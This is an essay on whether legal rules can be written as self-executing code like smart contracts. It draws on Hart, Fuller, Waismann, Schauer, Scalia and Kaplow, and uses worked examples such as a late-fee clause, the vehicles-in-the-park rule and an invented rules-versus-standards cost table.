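# Can legal rules be hardcoded like smart contracts? Purpose, interpretation and the record of law written as code

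## What it would mean to hardcode a legal rule

To hardcode a legal rule is to write it as a computer program that fixes the output for every possible input in advance, and whose output takes effect without anyone interpreting it. Ordinarily, a legislature or two contracting parties write a text, and later somebody (an official, a judge, often just the parties themselves) decides what it requires in a particular case. Supporters of hardcoding hope to remove that later decision, along with the delay and inconsistency it brings.

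Defenders of hardcoding usually model it on the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds or moves assets automatically when coded conditions are met. Critics answer that nobody can apply a legal rule well without reading it in light of its purpose, and that no finite program captures a purpose in full. Who is right depends partly on what hardcoding is supposed to achieve, and its defenders make different claims about that.

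### How a smart contract runs

The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in 1994. Szabo (1996), in *Smart Contracts*, defined one as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the protocols by which the parties carry them out. His first example was the vending machine, in which a simple mechanism compares the buyer's coins with the price and dispenses the goods and change. The seller need not trust the buyer or sue anyone. This works as long as breaking into the machine costs more than the coins inside are worth. Szabo proposed building other contract terms, such as a lender's claim on a borrower's property, into hardware and software in the same way, to make breaking the contract expensive.

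In *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2019) explains blockchain smart contracts by starting from the limits of a vending machine. The machine sells only snacks, and buyers cannot see its program. It cannot be threatened, but the technician with the key might be, and a thief can break the glass. A better platform would run any program, publish the code, spread control over many people and deal in digital assets. A blockchain does roughly that. It is a ledger of transactions. Every participant can keep a full copy, and no single copy is the master. Participants accept a new transaction only if the right party has signed it cryptographically and it is consistent with the ledger's history.

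Ethereum is a blockchain that stores programs as well as payments. Its programmers' guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, describes a smart contract as code and data at an address on the chain, with its own balance. People use a contract by sending transactions that call its functions. The guide's sample program is a vending machine that starts with 100 cupcakes and charges one ether (Ethereum's currency) for each. A buyer calls the "purchase" function, specifies how many cupcakes to buy and sends the payment. The program checks that the payment is at least one ether per cupcake, then that enough cupcakes remain. If both checks pass, it moves that many cupcakes from the machine's stock to the buyer's account. Otherwise, the balances don't change.

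Every computer that validates the ledger runs these same steps on the same data, and none of the steps lets a buyer object. *Smart contract*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes in its definition that all the computers must derive the same result, which then goes on the ledger. By default, nobody can delete the contract or reverse what it has done.

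That matters even in the sample cupcake program, which checks that the payment is "at least" the price but has no line that returns a surplus. A buyer who sends five ether for three cupcakes gets three cupcakes and no change. The owner also has no function for withdrawing the money. This is a teaching example, and a real shop would use a longer program. Still, a human shopkeeper would return the extra two ether without being told to.

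A smart contract also cannot read data from outside the ledger. If its terms depend on whether a parcel arrived or on the price of a share, it relies on an oracle to supply those facts. The oracle may be one trusted person, an automatic data source or a group that votes.

The contract itself allows no appeal, but the people who run the network can still agree to change the ledger. Most Ethereum users did so in 2016, after someone drained The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract.

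### Two meanings of "code is law"

The phrase "code is law" is older than Ethereum, and it began as a warning. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig used it to mean that software regulates behaviour as law does. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) compared code to the powers that earlier generations had feared, including government, social norms and the market. The internet's basic protocols carried data without identifying the sender or the content, which protected free speech but also made child pornography hard to police. People had written these protocols and could alter this balance by adding others on top. For instance, a website that admits only adults might use a system that certifies only a visitor's age, or one that also reveals the visitor's name and address. Whoever designs the system decides how much privacy visitors keep. Lessig concluded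 that citizens should examine such designs as critically as they examine statutes.

Blockchain users later turned the phrase into a principle for settling disputes. As Crafa (2022) describes it in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi*, the published code prevails when the parties disagree, so a programming error counts as a feature of the deal. Crafa traces the principle to Lessig, but Lessig saw the power of code as a reason for the public to oversee it. Holders of the later view draw nearly the opposite conclusion from that power, that the code's results should be left alone.

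Szabo did not go that far. In his 1996 essay, he gives arbitrators a regular role in smart contracts and accepts that the need to enforce promises after a breach "can be minimized, but not eliminated". He also imagined a car loan in which a missed payment returns control of the car's keys to the bank, but he almost immediately made exceptions even to this rule about late payment. He added that the design should allow for hardship and that it would be rude to cut the engine at 75 miles an hour.

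### Rules, standards and two ways of reading

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule sets the test in advance, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, while a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to judge each case. Drivers can predict how a rule will apply, though it sometimes produces silly results. A standard can fit the circumstances better, but people may disagree about what it requires.

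Hardcoding suits rules. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, expects programming languages to work best in fields of law that rely on rules, where practitioners prize clarity and documents reuse the same patterns. His examples include wills and intellectual-property licences. A programmer can't encode a standard such as "reasonable speed" directly. The programmer can replace it with a number, or with a formula that accounts for rain and traffic, but that creates a new rule. Or the program can pause for a person to type in a judgement, but then it no longer applies the law by itself.

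A second distinction is between textualist and purposive interpretation. Textualists hold that a judge should apply the meaning the words had for a reasonable reader, even where that serves the law's aim badly. In purposive interpretation, a judge reads the text to serve the aim people made it for. Suppose an ambulance does 80 on a road with a limit of 65, and the legislature wrote no exception for ambulances. A textualist will probably say that the driver broke the limit, though they may regret that result. A judge who reads for purpose can ask what the limit is for and whether the legislature meant it to slow down ambulances.

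A program applies a rule differently from even a strictly textualist judge. The judge must still ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the words, even in cases the drafters never considered. Ordinary words always leave some of these cases unsettled, which philosophers call their open texture. When a rule is written as a program, the programmers have already determined the answer for any input it accepts, whether or not they thought about the case.

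### Three claims, and a late fee

The debate conflates three claims. The first, "expression", is that people can express a legal rule in code. The second, "application", is that the code can then apply the rule to cases without anyone interpreting it. The third, "finality", is that the result should stand and nobody should be able to override it.

Ethereum's guide for general readers, also called *Introduction to smart contracts*, makes the application claim when it says that two judges might read a contract differently and that smart contracts remove this possibility. The later "code is law" principle is a finality claim. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, as even a very simple rule shows.

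Take a lease under which a tenant who pays the rent after the fifth day of the month owes a fee of 50 dollars. As a program it might read:

```
if paid_at > end_of_fifth_day:
    fee = 50
else:
    fee = 0
```

Code seems able to express this kind of rule. Crafa gives a fuller example in Stipula, a language she and two colleagues developed for programming legal contracts. A magazine subscriber puts down a deposit. One month after the annual fee falls due, the program checks whether the subscriber has paid. If not, it sends the whole deposit to the publisher and ends the contract. The code is about 25 lines long.

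Application is harder. Suppose the tenant orders a bank transfer on the fourth and the money arrives on the sixth. The lease uses the word "pays", and someone has to interpret whether a tenant pays by sending the money or only when the landlord receives it. The program can produce an answer without an interpreter because the programmer settled the question before the case arose, by choosing which time to store in `paid_at`, quite possibly without noticing it. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) describes how code generally combines the enactment, interpretation and application of a rule in one step.

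If the rent goes through a bank, an oracle also has to report it, and whoever runs the oracle must decide what counts as payment. Grimmelmann illustrates this with a real dispute over a shipment of chicken, in which the buyer thought "chicken" meant young birds fit for broiling and the seller thought it meant any chicken. Whoever runs an oracle that reports whether "chicken" has arrived must choose between those meanings. Even the code's own meaning depends on agreement among the people who use the language. In the programming language Python, 3/2 gives 1 in version 2.7.15 and 1.5 in version 3.7.1. A lease that charged interest at "3/2 percent" would cost the tenant more after an upgrade.

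A defender of hardcoding can fairly reply that the parties could define payment as the moment the money reaches the landlord's address on the ledger. That settles the bank-transfer case, but the program needs another line for the tenant whose landlord has closed the address, and may need one more for the landlord who closed it because of a theft. The two sides mainly disagree about whether such additions ever end.

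Even if the program applies the lease correctly and the tenant did pay late, the fee shouldn't necessarily stand. The landlord may have said on the phone that the seventh would be fine. A court may also find the fee excessive, since the law can refuse to enforce a clause that both parties signed. Crafa gives excessive interest rates as an example. Some landlords may prefer to keep a fee in the lease that they mention to tenants but seldom collect. Levy observes in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* that contracts serve many functions besides formal enforcement, and that people do not always design their terms to be enforced. A program that deducts the fee on the sixth takes this choice away from the landlord as well as the tenant.

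Finality can appeal to people even if the code is wrong about the lease. Grimmelmann lists three worries that draw people to smart contracts: that judges will read an ambiguous text differently, that someone will bribe or threaten the judge, and that the loser will hide assets or leave the country. Only the first concerns how the text is applied. Someone who fears a corrupt court may reasonably prefer a program that nobody can influence, even if it is sometimes wrong.

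A contract written in code can also keep a person in charge. Another of Crafa's examples is a trial licence for software that forbids the customer to publish an evaluation during the trial. The program cannot detect a breach of that term, so the contract names an authority, who receives a tenth of the payment and can end the trial by sending the remaining money to whichever side deserves it. But Hildebrandt points out that once people can contest a result on grounds like good faith or unreasonableness, the vagueness that the code was supposed to remove is back.

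The three claims call for different evidence. Statutes translated into working programs bear mainly on expression. Experiments in which several people separately encode the same text also bear on application, because if careful encoders write programs that disagree, the text alone did not dictate the code. Other evidence about application comes from court cases in which a statute's wording conflicted with its purpose, and from government decisions made using fixed programs in situations their designers had not foreseen. Smart-contract exploits, in which someone uses a program in a way its code allows but its makers did not want, count against the claim about application. How users and courts responded to those exploits is evidence about finality. Language models need separate treatment because a model that reads a rule afresh in each case is doing the interpretation that hardcoding is meant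 to avoid. If models interpret rules well, that supports automating the law but may weaken the case for hardcoding it.

Showing that one claim is true therefore does little to establish the others. Tax software, for example, can compute millions of bills from a coded version of the statute, but a taxpayer who thinks the code contains the wrong rate can still go to court, as Crafa notes.

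## The argument that rules cannot be applied without their purpose

The objection from purpose challenges the claim that code can apply a rule well without an interpreter. It is decades older than smart contracts and grew out of a paper on the philosophy of language and a dispute between two legal philosophers about a rule banning vehicles from a park.

### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 while arguing against the view that experience can conclusively verify a statement about the physical world. Suppose someone checks that there is a cat next door by looking at it, stroking it and making it purr. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the way people have used the word "cat" so far would not settle whether to call it one. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019)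 define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies.

Waismann held that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture, since nobody knows where the next doubt will come from. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Chemists can define "gold" by its spectrum, but a substance might still turn up that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. The word "mother", an example closer to law, caused little trouble until technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child.

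Many philosophers now exempt words like "gold" from open texture because they expect science to settle the boundaries of such words eventually. This hardly helps people who draft laws, because most of their words ("car", "residence", "payment") name things people made or arranged. The exemption for mathematical concepts matters more for programs. Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart* that Waismann contrasted the closed texture of these concepts with the open texture of empirical ones.

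Waismann himself saw the parallel with legislation. In a later book, he called a closed system of laws that could resolve any imaginable conflict "a Utopian fantasy" (quoted in Bix, 1991, *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*).

### The park and the railway station

The Oxford legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes count. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. Deduction can't settle cases in the penumbra, because logic doesn't determine how to classify a particular thing. Someone has to decide, and a sensible decision will take account of the rule's purpose.

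Hart also described a judge who refuses to do this, and the description would serve quite well as a specification for a hardcoded rule. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out three of its features and treats them as necessary and sufficient in every context. As a program:

```
def is_vehicle(x):
    return (x.normally_used_on_land
            and x.can_carry_a_person
            and x.self_propelled)
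```

This definition includes an electric toy car but excludes bicycles and aeroplanes. Hart thought a judge who decided cases so blindly might as well toss a penny.

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought that Hart relied too much on a rule's words, even in the core. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked what should happen if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and neighbours who found it ugly invoked the rule against vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, so it meets all three conditions above. Fuller argued that ordinary cars seem easy because every plausible purpose of the rule gives the same answer, so people don't notice that they have considered its purpose. A noisy car, for example, has to stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians.

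Fuller's other example was a statute that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring at three in the morning while he waited for a delayed train. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would be unfaithful to the law. A program connected to a reliable sleep detector would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket.

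Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the sleeping passenger a better example than the truck, because one might argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger was physiologically asleep. Schauer also thinks that Fuller misread his own examples. The truck is a puzzle only because it is so plainly a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have cited the rule. Words therefore do carry meaning apart from the purpose of a particular rule, and Fuller's examples show that their clear meaning can give a bad result.

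That seems right, and it means a coded rule can go wrong in two ways. It can arbitrarily settle a case that the wording leaves open, as the program does when it decides whether the toy car is a "vehicle". It can also follow the wording when doing so conflicts with the rule's purpose. The sleeping passenger is a case of over-inclusion, because the wording covers him although the purpose does not. The man with the blanket is a case of under-inclusion, because he never slept but is exactly the kind of person the statute was for.

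### Why the drafters cannot finish the list

Hart argued that even more careful drafters could not write a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance, because lawmakers work under two handicaps. He made the argument in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*.

One problem is ignorance of fact. If the world had a finite number of features, and lawmakers knew every way these could combine, they could provide for each combination. Even that would be hard, because forty yes-or-no features give about a trillion combinations. The drafters of the park rule name one or two features and ignore the rest, and sooner or later one of the ignored features matters.

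Hart called the second handicap indeterminacy of aim. Lawmakers who ban cars, buses and motorcycles from a park have decided that peace there is worth losing them. They have not decided whether to give up some of that peace so that children can enjoy electric toy cars, because nobody raised the question. When the case arises, someone has to choose between the two interests, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

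This is the more serious problem for hardcoding. Better forecasting can reduce ignorance of fact, but even a complete record of what the lawmakers wanted would contain no answer about the toy car. A programmer who writes one in is making law rather than recording it. Hart accepted that freezing a rule's meaning brings certainty, though he thought it meant settling questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

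Bix argues that Hart borrowed Waismann's term for a different idea. Waismann was concerned with events that nobody can yet imagine, whereas Hart's lawmakers could easily have thought of roller skates. The longer a drafter spent listing things that might enter a park, the more the remaining surprises would be of Waismann's kind. Bix also reads Hart as giving policy reasons for leaving judges some discretion, rather than proving from the nature of language that they must have it. If this reading is correct, the case against hardcoding is weaker than it may first appear, because a legal system can freeze its rules. Doing so has drawbacks, but how serious they are is open to dispute.

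### The argument in four premises

Hart and Fuller were writing about judges. Applied to programs, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any finite list of conditions leaves some cases unsettled.
2. Settling those cases well depends on the purpose of the rule.
3. A purpose put into words is itself open-textured, so adding it to the list does not complete the list.
4. A program returns an answer for every input, including the unsettled cases.

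It follows that a hardcoded rule will sometimes give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

The claim that lists leave cases unsettled is convincing when the conditions concern the physical or social world. For example, a list may not settle whether an electric bicycle is self-propelled if its motor runs only while the rider pedals. A new line of code can settle that, but the next design will need another. The claim fails for conditions inside a formal system. Whether an Ethereum address holds at least one ether always has a definite answer, because the ledger defines what holding ether is. Such conditions use closed concepts in Waismann's sense, and they suit smart contracts best. Still, a closed condition guarantees only that there is an answer, which may be a bad one. The cupcake program's test was definite, but the program kept the surplus when a buyer overpaid. The premise should therefore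 also cover cases that a list settles badly, like that of the sleeping passenger.

The dependence on purpose has exceptions too. Hart observed that it doesn't matter which side of the road the law prescribes as long as it prescribes one, so a coin toss would have settled the choice well enough. He also allowed that a judge may deliberately keep to the ordinary meaning of a criminal statute out of fairness to the accused. The premise also depends on what "well" means. It need not mean "morally well", since Hart pointed out that a Nazi court choosing the sentence most likely to terrorise the public was also reasoning intelligently from a purpose. But a person who mainly wants a predictable answer may not judge a decision by whether it serves the rule's aim, and Schauer has defended rules partly on grounds of predictability.

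The claim that a stated purpose is itself open-textured resembles Hart's point about canons of interpretation, the general maxims that lawyers use to read statutes. The canons also contain general terms, and they can't supply their own interpretation. But Hart added that they reduce uncertainty even if they never remove it. Each clause that a programmer adds might likewise leave fewer or rarer cases open. The claim shows that this work never ends, but not whether the code becomes good enough to use along the way.

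The premise about programs needs a qualification, because a programmer can make a program stop or refer a case to a person when it meets a doubt the programmer anticipated. But if a toy car and a lorry both reach the program as the same three "true" values, no later line of code can tell them apart. In a smart contract, stopping is also an outcome, because the money stays where it was. Judges can also overlook a doubt, as Hart's blind judge does. But the judge hears about the actual toy car, and the child's parents can point out that it is three feet long.

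Supporters of "code is law" can instead answer that the program never errs, because there is no rule apart from the program. Hart discussed a very similar idea using a game with an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but the scoring rule still exists, and the scorer can misapply it. If the score were whatever the scorer announced, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Parties who treat code as their whole agreement have chosen a game like that, although with an extremely consistent scorer. They can't complain of mistakes, but they have also given up the rule that the code was supposed to apply.

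### An "unless" clause for the park

An obvious repair is to write the purpose into the rule, so that the park excludes vehicles unless excluding them would defeat the rule's purpose:

```
if is_vehicle(x) and not exclusion_defeats_purpose(x):
    exclude(x)
```

A programmer now has to write the function `exclusion_defeats_purpose`. Suppose they decide the rule's purpose is quiet and admit anything that makes less than 55 decibels of noise. That lets in the memorial truck and the toy car, along with an electric van doing 40 miles an hour past the playground. The programmer then adds safety as a purpose and sets a speed limit of walking pace. That keeps out the van, but it also keeps out an ambulance on its way to someone who has collapsed by the pond.

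Saving that person's life was probably never among the purposes of the park rule. It is an outside purpose that outweighs the rule, so the programmer needs a list of such purposes and a way to rank them. The toy car is still a problem too. At walking pace and 50 decibels, it still annoys people on the benches. Nobody had decided how much annoyance to accept for the sake of the children's fun, so the programmer decides it by picking a number.

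The noise limit can also give the wrong result. A gardener's cart may exceed 55 decibels only because it beeps to warn people behind it when it reverses. The programmer could add "unless applying the noise limit would defeat the purpose of the noise limit", but this clause would need another function of the same kind, and so on without end.

Moreover, the "unless" clause deals only with over-inclusion. A man with a loudspeaker is not a vehicle, so to catch him the rule would need a second clause covering anything else that disturbs the park. With both clauses in place, the word "vehicle" no longer affects the outcome. The rule has become a standard, "do not disturb the park", and a person, such as a keeper at the gate, would again have to apply it. Logics that represent purposes explicitly can make the ranking of those purposes tidier, but someone still has to supply the ranking.

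Hart thought a rule could have open-ended exceptions, and wrote that a rule ending with the word "unless" is still a rule. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may break that promise in order to care for a person who is dangerously ill, and nobody concludes from this that there was never a rule about keeping promises. People can follow a rule whose exceptions are unfinished, but a program needs a finished version before it can run.

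### What Wittgenstein adds

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too. If following a rule always meant interpreting it, every interpretation would itself need interpreting. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. This grasp shows in how people who share a practice act and correct one another.

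Wittgenstein's example suggests that the regress of purposes in the park is not limited to loose words such as "quiet", since "add two" is about as exact as an instruction can be. The two lines of thought are historically close. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, finds that Waismann took a key example almost directly from Wittgenstein, whose drafts he had seen. Wittgenstein also remarked, in a passage Bix quotes, that the use of a word is clearly laid down only in normal cases.

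A computer avoids the pupil's problem in one sense, because its circuits carry on past 1,000 without needing an explanation. But a program that stores numbers in 16 bits will typically go from 32,766 to −32,768 when it adds two. That counts as an error because of how people add, not because of anything in the machine. Whether a coded rule gives the correct result therefore depends on its users' standard, even when the code contains no open-textured words.

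Wittgenstein's remarks do not imply that every application of a rule is open to dispute. Fuller relied on the slogan "meaning is use" to argue that a word's meaning depends on the particular context. Schauer replies that Wittgenstein was talking about the conventions of a whole community. Those conventions can change over the years and still be firm enough at any given time for people to tell who is breaking them.

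### No fixed list, or no computation?

The argument supports the conclusion that no fixed list of conditions suffices, but not the broader conclusion that no computation could apply a rule well. Its first three premises are about lists and words, and they apply equally to judges. If they ruled out machines, they would also rule out judges, who have finite brains and no complete list either.

A judge has the actual case, a sense of what the rule is for, and the authority to choose when the purpose does not settle the answer. The argument does not show that a program could not take in a full description of a case and weigh the purposes then. If such a program always returned the same output for the same input, its makers would in a thin sense have fixed its answers in advance. But nobody would have chosen those answers by writing down conditions, and the parties could not work them out by reading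 the code, so the program would keep little of what attracts people to hardcoding.

Hildebrandt points out that a system trained on past data has to assume that future cases will resemble past ones, because nobody can train it on the future. This is a limit, but judges also learn from past cases, and how well each handles new ones is an empirical question.

Indeterminacy of aim also raises a problem of authority. If there is no answer about the toy car until someone chooses one, a computer might choose as sensibly as any judge, but park users could still object that nobody had given it the right to choose.

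### How much of the law is clear

Hart would not have wanted anyone to use his argument against rules in general. He warned that preoccupation with the penumbra leads to as much confusion as ignoring it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he wrote that the life of the law consists largely of determinate rules, which officials and private individuals can follow without making a fresh judgement each time.

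He also explained that such rules work where one easily identified fact nearly always outweighs everything else. Lawmakers can ban killing because few circumstances change how people regard it, and those few, such as self-defence, are fairly simple to state. Rules also work for the formalities of transferring land, because people mainly need some procedure that everyone can recognise. But in negligence law, what counts as reasonable care varies so much with the situation that lawmakers leave it to a standard, which courts fill in case by case.

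This gives a usable test for which rules to hardcode, and a late fee meets it better than a duty of care does. It also fits Fuller's account of easy cases. If every plausible purpose of a rule leads to the same answer, a program can give that answer without representing purpose.

Hardcoding a rule causes trouble in cases at the rule's boundary. Hart's clear cases are clear because they are familiar, recur in similar contexts and meet with general agreement. A program applies the same test even when none of this is true. If 999 in every 1,000 cases are clear, a program that decides a million cases a year will decide a thousand unclear ones, and its output will look the same for both kinds. Neither Hart nor Fuller estimated the real proportion, which must vary greatly from one rule to another.

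### The objection restated for code

Hildebrandt and the legal scholar Laurence Diver have updated this argument. Hildebrandt argues that to turn a legal norm into code, programmers must formalise it so that consequences follow by deduction, and remove ambiguity by fixing the exact scope of each term. The code then "freezes the future", because it can't adapt to circumstances its makers did not foresee. Programmers can add branches for more and more conditions, but she expects the decision trees always to lag behind events. Courts can stretch a term like "reasonableness" to cover a new situation, and she considers this flexibility a strength of written law.

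Hart treats the future as unknown. Hildebrandt adds a point that is not in Hart, which is that people anticipate how others will treat their actions and adjust to any measure used to judge them. Once the park publishes its three-part test for vehicles, a manufacturer can design a buggy that narrowly fails it. Even a drafter who knew everything about the present would face this problem.

Hildebrandt's other main concern is the right to contest a decision. In her view, legal certainty includes being able to challenge an official's reading of a rule before an independent court, so predictable answers alone do not provide it. She somewhat overstates the advantage of written law over code. Courts adapt a written rule only when someone brings a case, and few tenants will go to court over a 50-dollar fee. A legislature can also amend code as it does statutes. But her point holds where code takes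 effect at once and the person it affects has no way to contest the result.

Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, calls this condition "computational legalism", an extreme form of unreflective rule-following that code can impose on people. Diver focuses mostly on software that private companies write, such as the programs inside household devices, which shapes behaviour without the procedures that constrain a legislature. Courts usually examine such software after it has taken effect. Diver wants it scrutinised while designers are still writing it, and proposes standards it should meet before release. These include some choice for the user, built-in delay, oversight and a way to contest the result. A smart contract could meet several of these standards, for instance by waiting a week before moving the money and naming someone who can stop the transfer, but that would bring back a human decision.

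## The case for fixing the law's meaning in advance

Each safeguard Diver proposes gives a person another chance to change the result. Defenders of fixed rules reply that the person may change a right result into a wrong one. They usually accept Hart's and Fuller's point that any rule will sometimes give a wrong result, but they doubt that letting officials correct those results would reduce mistakes overall.

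### Why a rule should bind even when it misfires

Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, defended rules as a way of dividing power among decision-makers, and he summarised his account in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). For Schauer, a rule is a generalisation that people have "entrenched". Lawmakers set a minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, because they want responsible drivers. The rule is both over- and under-inclusive, because some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some forty-year-olds don't. An official could treat the age limit as a rule of thumb and give a careful fifteen-year-old a licence. But then officials would decide every case by asking whether the driver is responsible, and the age limit would make no difference. A rule exists only so far as it gives officials a reason to refuse the fifteen-year-old even when refusing does nothing for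 road safety.

On this view, having a rule at all means accepting some bad results, such as the one for Fuller's sleeping passenger. Schauer's first reason for accepting them is that we should compare whole procedures rather than single cases. Suppose officials who stick to a rule get six cases in a thousand wrong, while officials who may depart from it get ten wrong. Each of the six looks indefensible, and an official with the power to correct them might well do so. But the same power would lead to other mistakes, because officials misjudge what is just and overrate their own judgement. Schauer invented these figures as an illustration, and he thought the real balance would vary with the officials, the country and the period. He also considered how much harm each mistake does, so six serious mistakes could be worse than ten minor ones.

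His second reason concerns authority. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Even if Congress were right that thirty-five would now be a better test of maturity, most people would deny that it may simply apply thirty-five. Schauer is similarly reluctant to let a police officer add an exception to the list of emergencies in which police may eavesdrop without a court order, even if the eavesdropping would be for the best.

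Schauer objects to the compromise of letting officials decide case by case while telling them to give weight to the value of having rules. They would also decide how much weight to give it, he argues, and would usually decide in favour of their own power. He calls the underlying problem the "asymmetry of authority", meaning that it may be rational for an official to do what she thinks best and equally rational for the system's designer to stop her. Stopping her is hard because people dislike punishing someone whose disobedience turned out well. Code solves this more thoroughly because it leaves the official no way to disobey.

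Schauer did not want this for every official, though. In his account of American law, rules have presumptive force. A judge normally follows the rule without a full inquiry, but takes a quick look at the wider situation and departs from the rule if the result is bad enough. He thought a society might reasonably want judges to provide this safeguard. A hardcoded rule lacks it, so his argument supports hardcoding only where the rule is more reliable than the people who would otherwise decide and its worst mistakes are tolerable.

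### Judges who tie their own hands

Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, was more enthusiastic about rules. In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, Scalia (1989) argued that courts making law through their decisions should prefer announcing a general rule to weighing all the circumstances and leaving the next case open. He conceded that every rule "has a few corners that do not quite fit", but thought lawyers overrated perfection. He observed that children will accept a ban on afternoon television, or on all television, but not a ban that spares a brother or sister. Litigants may feel similarly mistreated when told that an earlier case had nine relevant factors and theirs has ten.

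Scalia also valued predictability, which requires that people can find out what the law is. Nero was said to post his edicts high on columns, where they were harder to read and so easier to break. More unusually, Scalia argued that a judge who announces a rule must follow it in the next case, even when her politics favor a different result. If she instead decides "on balance", she stays free to follow her politics, and critics will find it very difficult to show that two such decisions are inconsistent. Rules can also give judges courage, since it is easier to free a hated prisoner by citing a settled rule than by saying that, on balance, the trial may have been unfair.

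Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, criticises the Supreme Court's flexible standards for producing inconsistent results in lower courts. Lam (2025), in *Fewer Rules, Better People*, denies that stricter enforcement produces less biased outcomes than discretion. The two positions are compatible, because a rule applied consistently can reproduce its author's bias in every case.

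A program seems to offer what Scalia wanted in a purer form, since it treats identical inputs identically and has no political sympathies. But the inputs may omit a relevant difference between two cases or introduce an irrelevant one. If two tenants tell their banks to pay the rent on the same day and one bank is slower, the late-fee program charges only the tenant with the slower bank. And for a tenant who can't read code, a published program is about as hard to read as the edicts Nero is said to have posted high on columns.

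Scalia also left room for discretion, agreeing with Aristotle that personal judgement should govern where no general rule can cover every contingency. How much discretion people want to allow depends a good deal on who will exercise it. Schauer, for example, disagreed with Scalia about how far judges may revise rules, but admitted he was glad that Scalia felt bound by rules, given Scalia's moral and political views.

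### What a rule costs, and when it pays

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice in terms of costs. A rule typically costs more to create, because lawmakers must work out its content beforehand. A standard tends to cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. The choice therefore depends on how often people will use the law. Leaving mistakes aside, the break-even number of cases is:

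```
extra cost of drafting the rule / saving per case
```

A housing agency might have to choose between a standard, "a reasonable fee for unreasonable lateness", and a rule, "50 dollars after the fifth day". All figures in this example are invented. The rule costs $400,000 more to draft, because the agency has to study rents and bank delays and hold hearings. Each case then costs $50 to resolve under the rule, compared with $250 under the standard, so the rule breaks even at 400,000 / 200 = 2,000 cases. With 300 cases the agency should choose the standard, and with 50,000 the rule saves $9.6 million overall.

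"Cases" here includes everyday uses of the rule as well as lawsuits. A tenant who reads the rule and pays on the fourth has applied it with almost no effort. Kaplow adds that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule whose requirements they can easily work out than a standard that gets its content only after they act.

Wrong results change the sum. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases and the standard in 2%, and each wrong answer does $3,000 of harm. The rule's extra mistakes then cost 3% of $3,000, or $90 a case, which cuts the saving to $110. The break-even number becomes:

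```
extra drafting cost /
(saving per case - extra error rate of the rule x harm per error)
```

| Rule's error rate | Standard's error rate | Harm per error | Net saving per case | Break-even number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | $200 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 2% | $3,000 | $110 | about 3,640 |
| 5% | 2% | $10,000 | −$100 | never |
| 5% | 8% | $3,000 | $290 | about 1,380 |

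At $10,000 an error, which might be the harm if a late payment led to eviction, the rule never pays for itself, and each further case adds to the loss. With these error rates, the rule stops paying for itself once the harm per error exceeds about $6,670. The last row shows the situation Schauer had in mind, in which adjudicators make more mistakes than the rule does. Fuller and Schauer disagree largely about which row describes a given area of law, which is a factual question.

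Writing the rule as code changes all of these figures. The rule costs almost nothing to apply but more to draft, because programmers must settle and test details that a legislature could leave to the courts. The error rate probably rises too, because a clerk applying a rule on paper may quietly waive the fee for a tenant who was in hospital, while code would charge it unless programmed with that exception.

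Automatic enforcement has the further advantage of giving people no evidence that the state is too weak to enforce its rules. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, analyse states that sometimes leave their laws unenforced because enforcement is costly. When such a state leaves a rule unenforced, people can be fairly sure it is weak, so they can break the rule with some impunity. An unenforced standard is a less clear sign of weakness, and people may obey it out of uncertainty.

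Kaplow also separates when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed the law is. A rule can have forty conditions, though critics who call rules crude often compare a simple rule with a subtle standard. A computer can easily apply all forty, so some over-inclusion reflects the limits of clerks rather than of rules. Computing can also help standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction reduce the uncertainty of standards, and so favour law that develops case by case.

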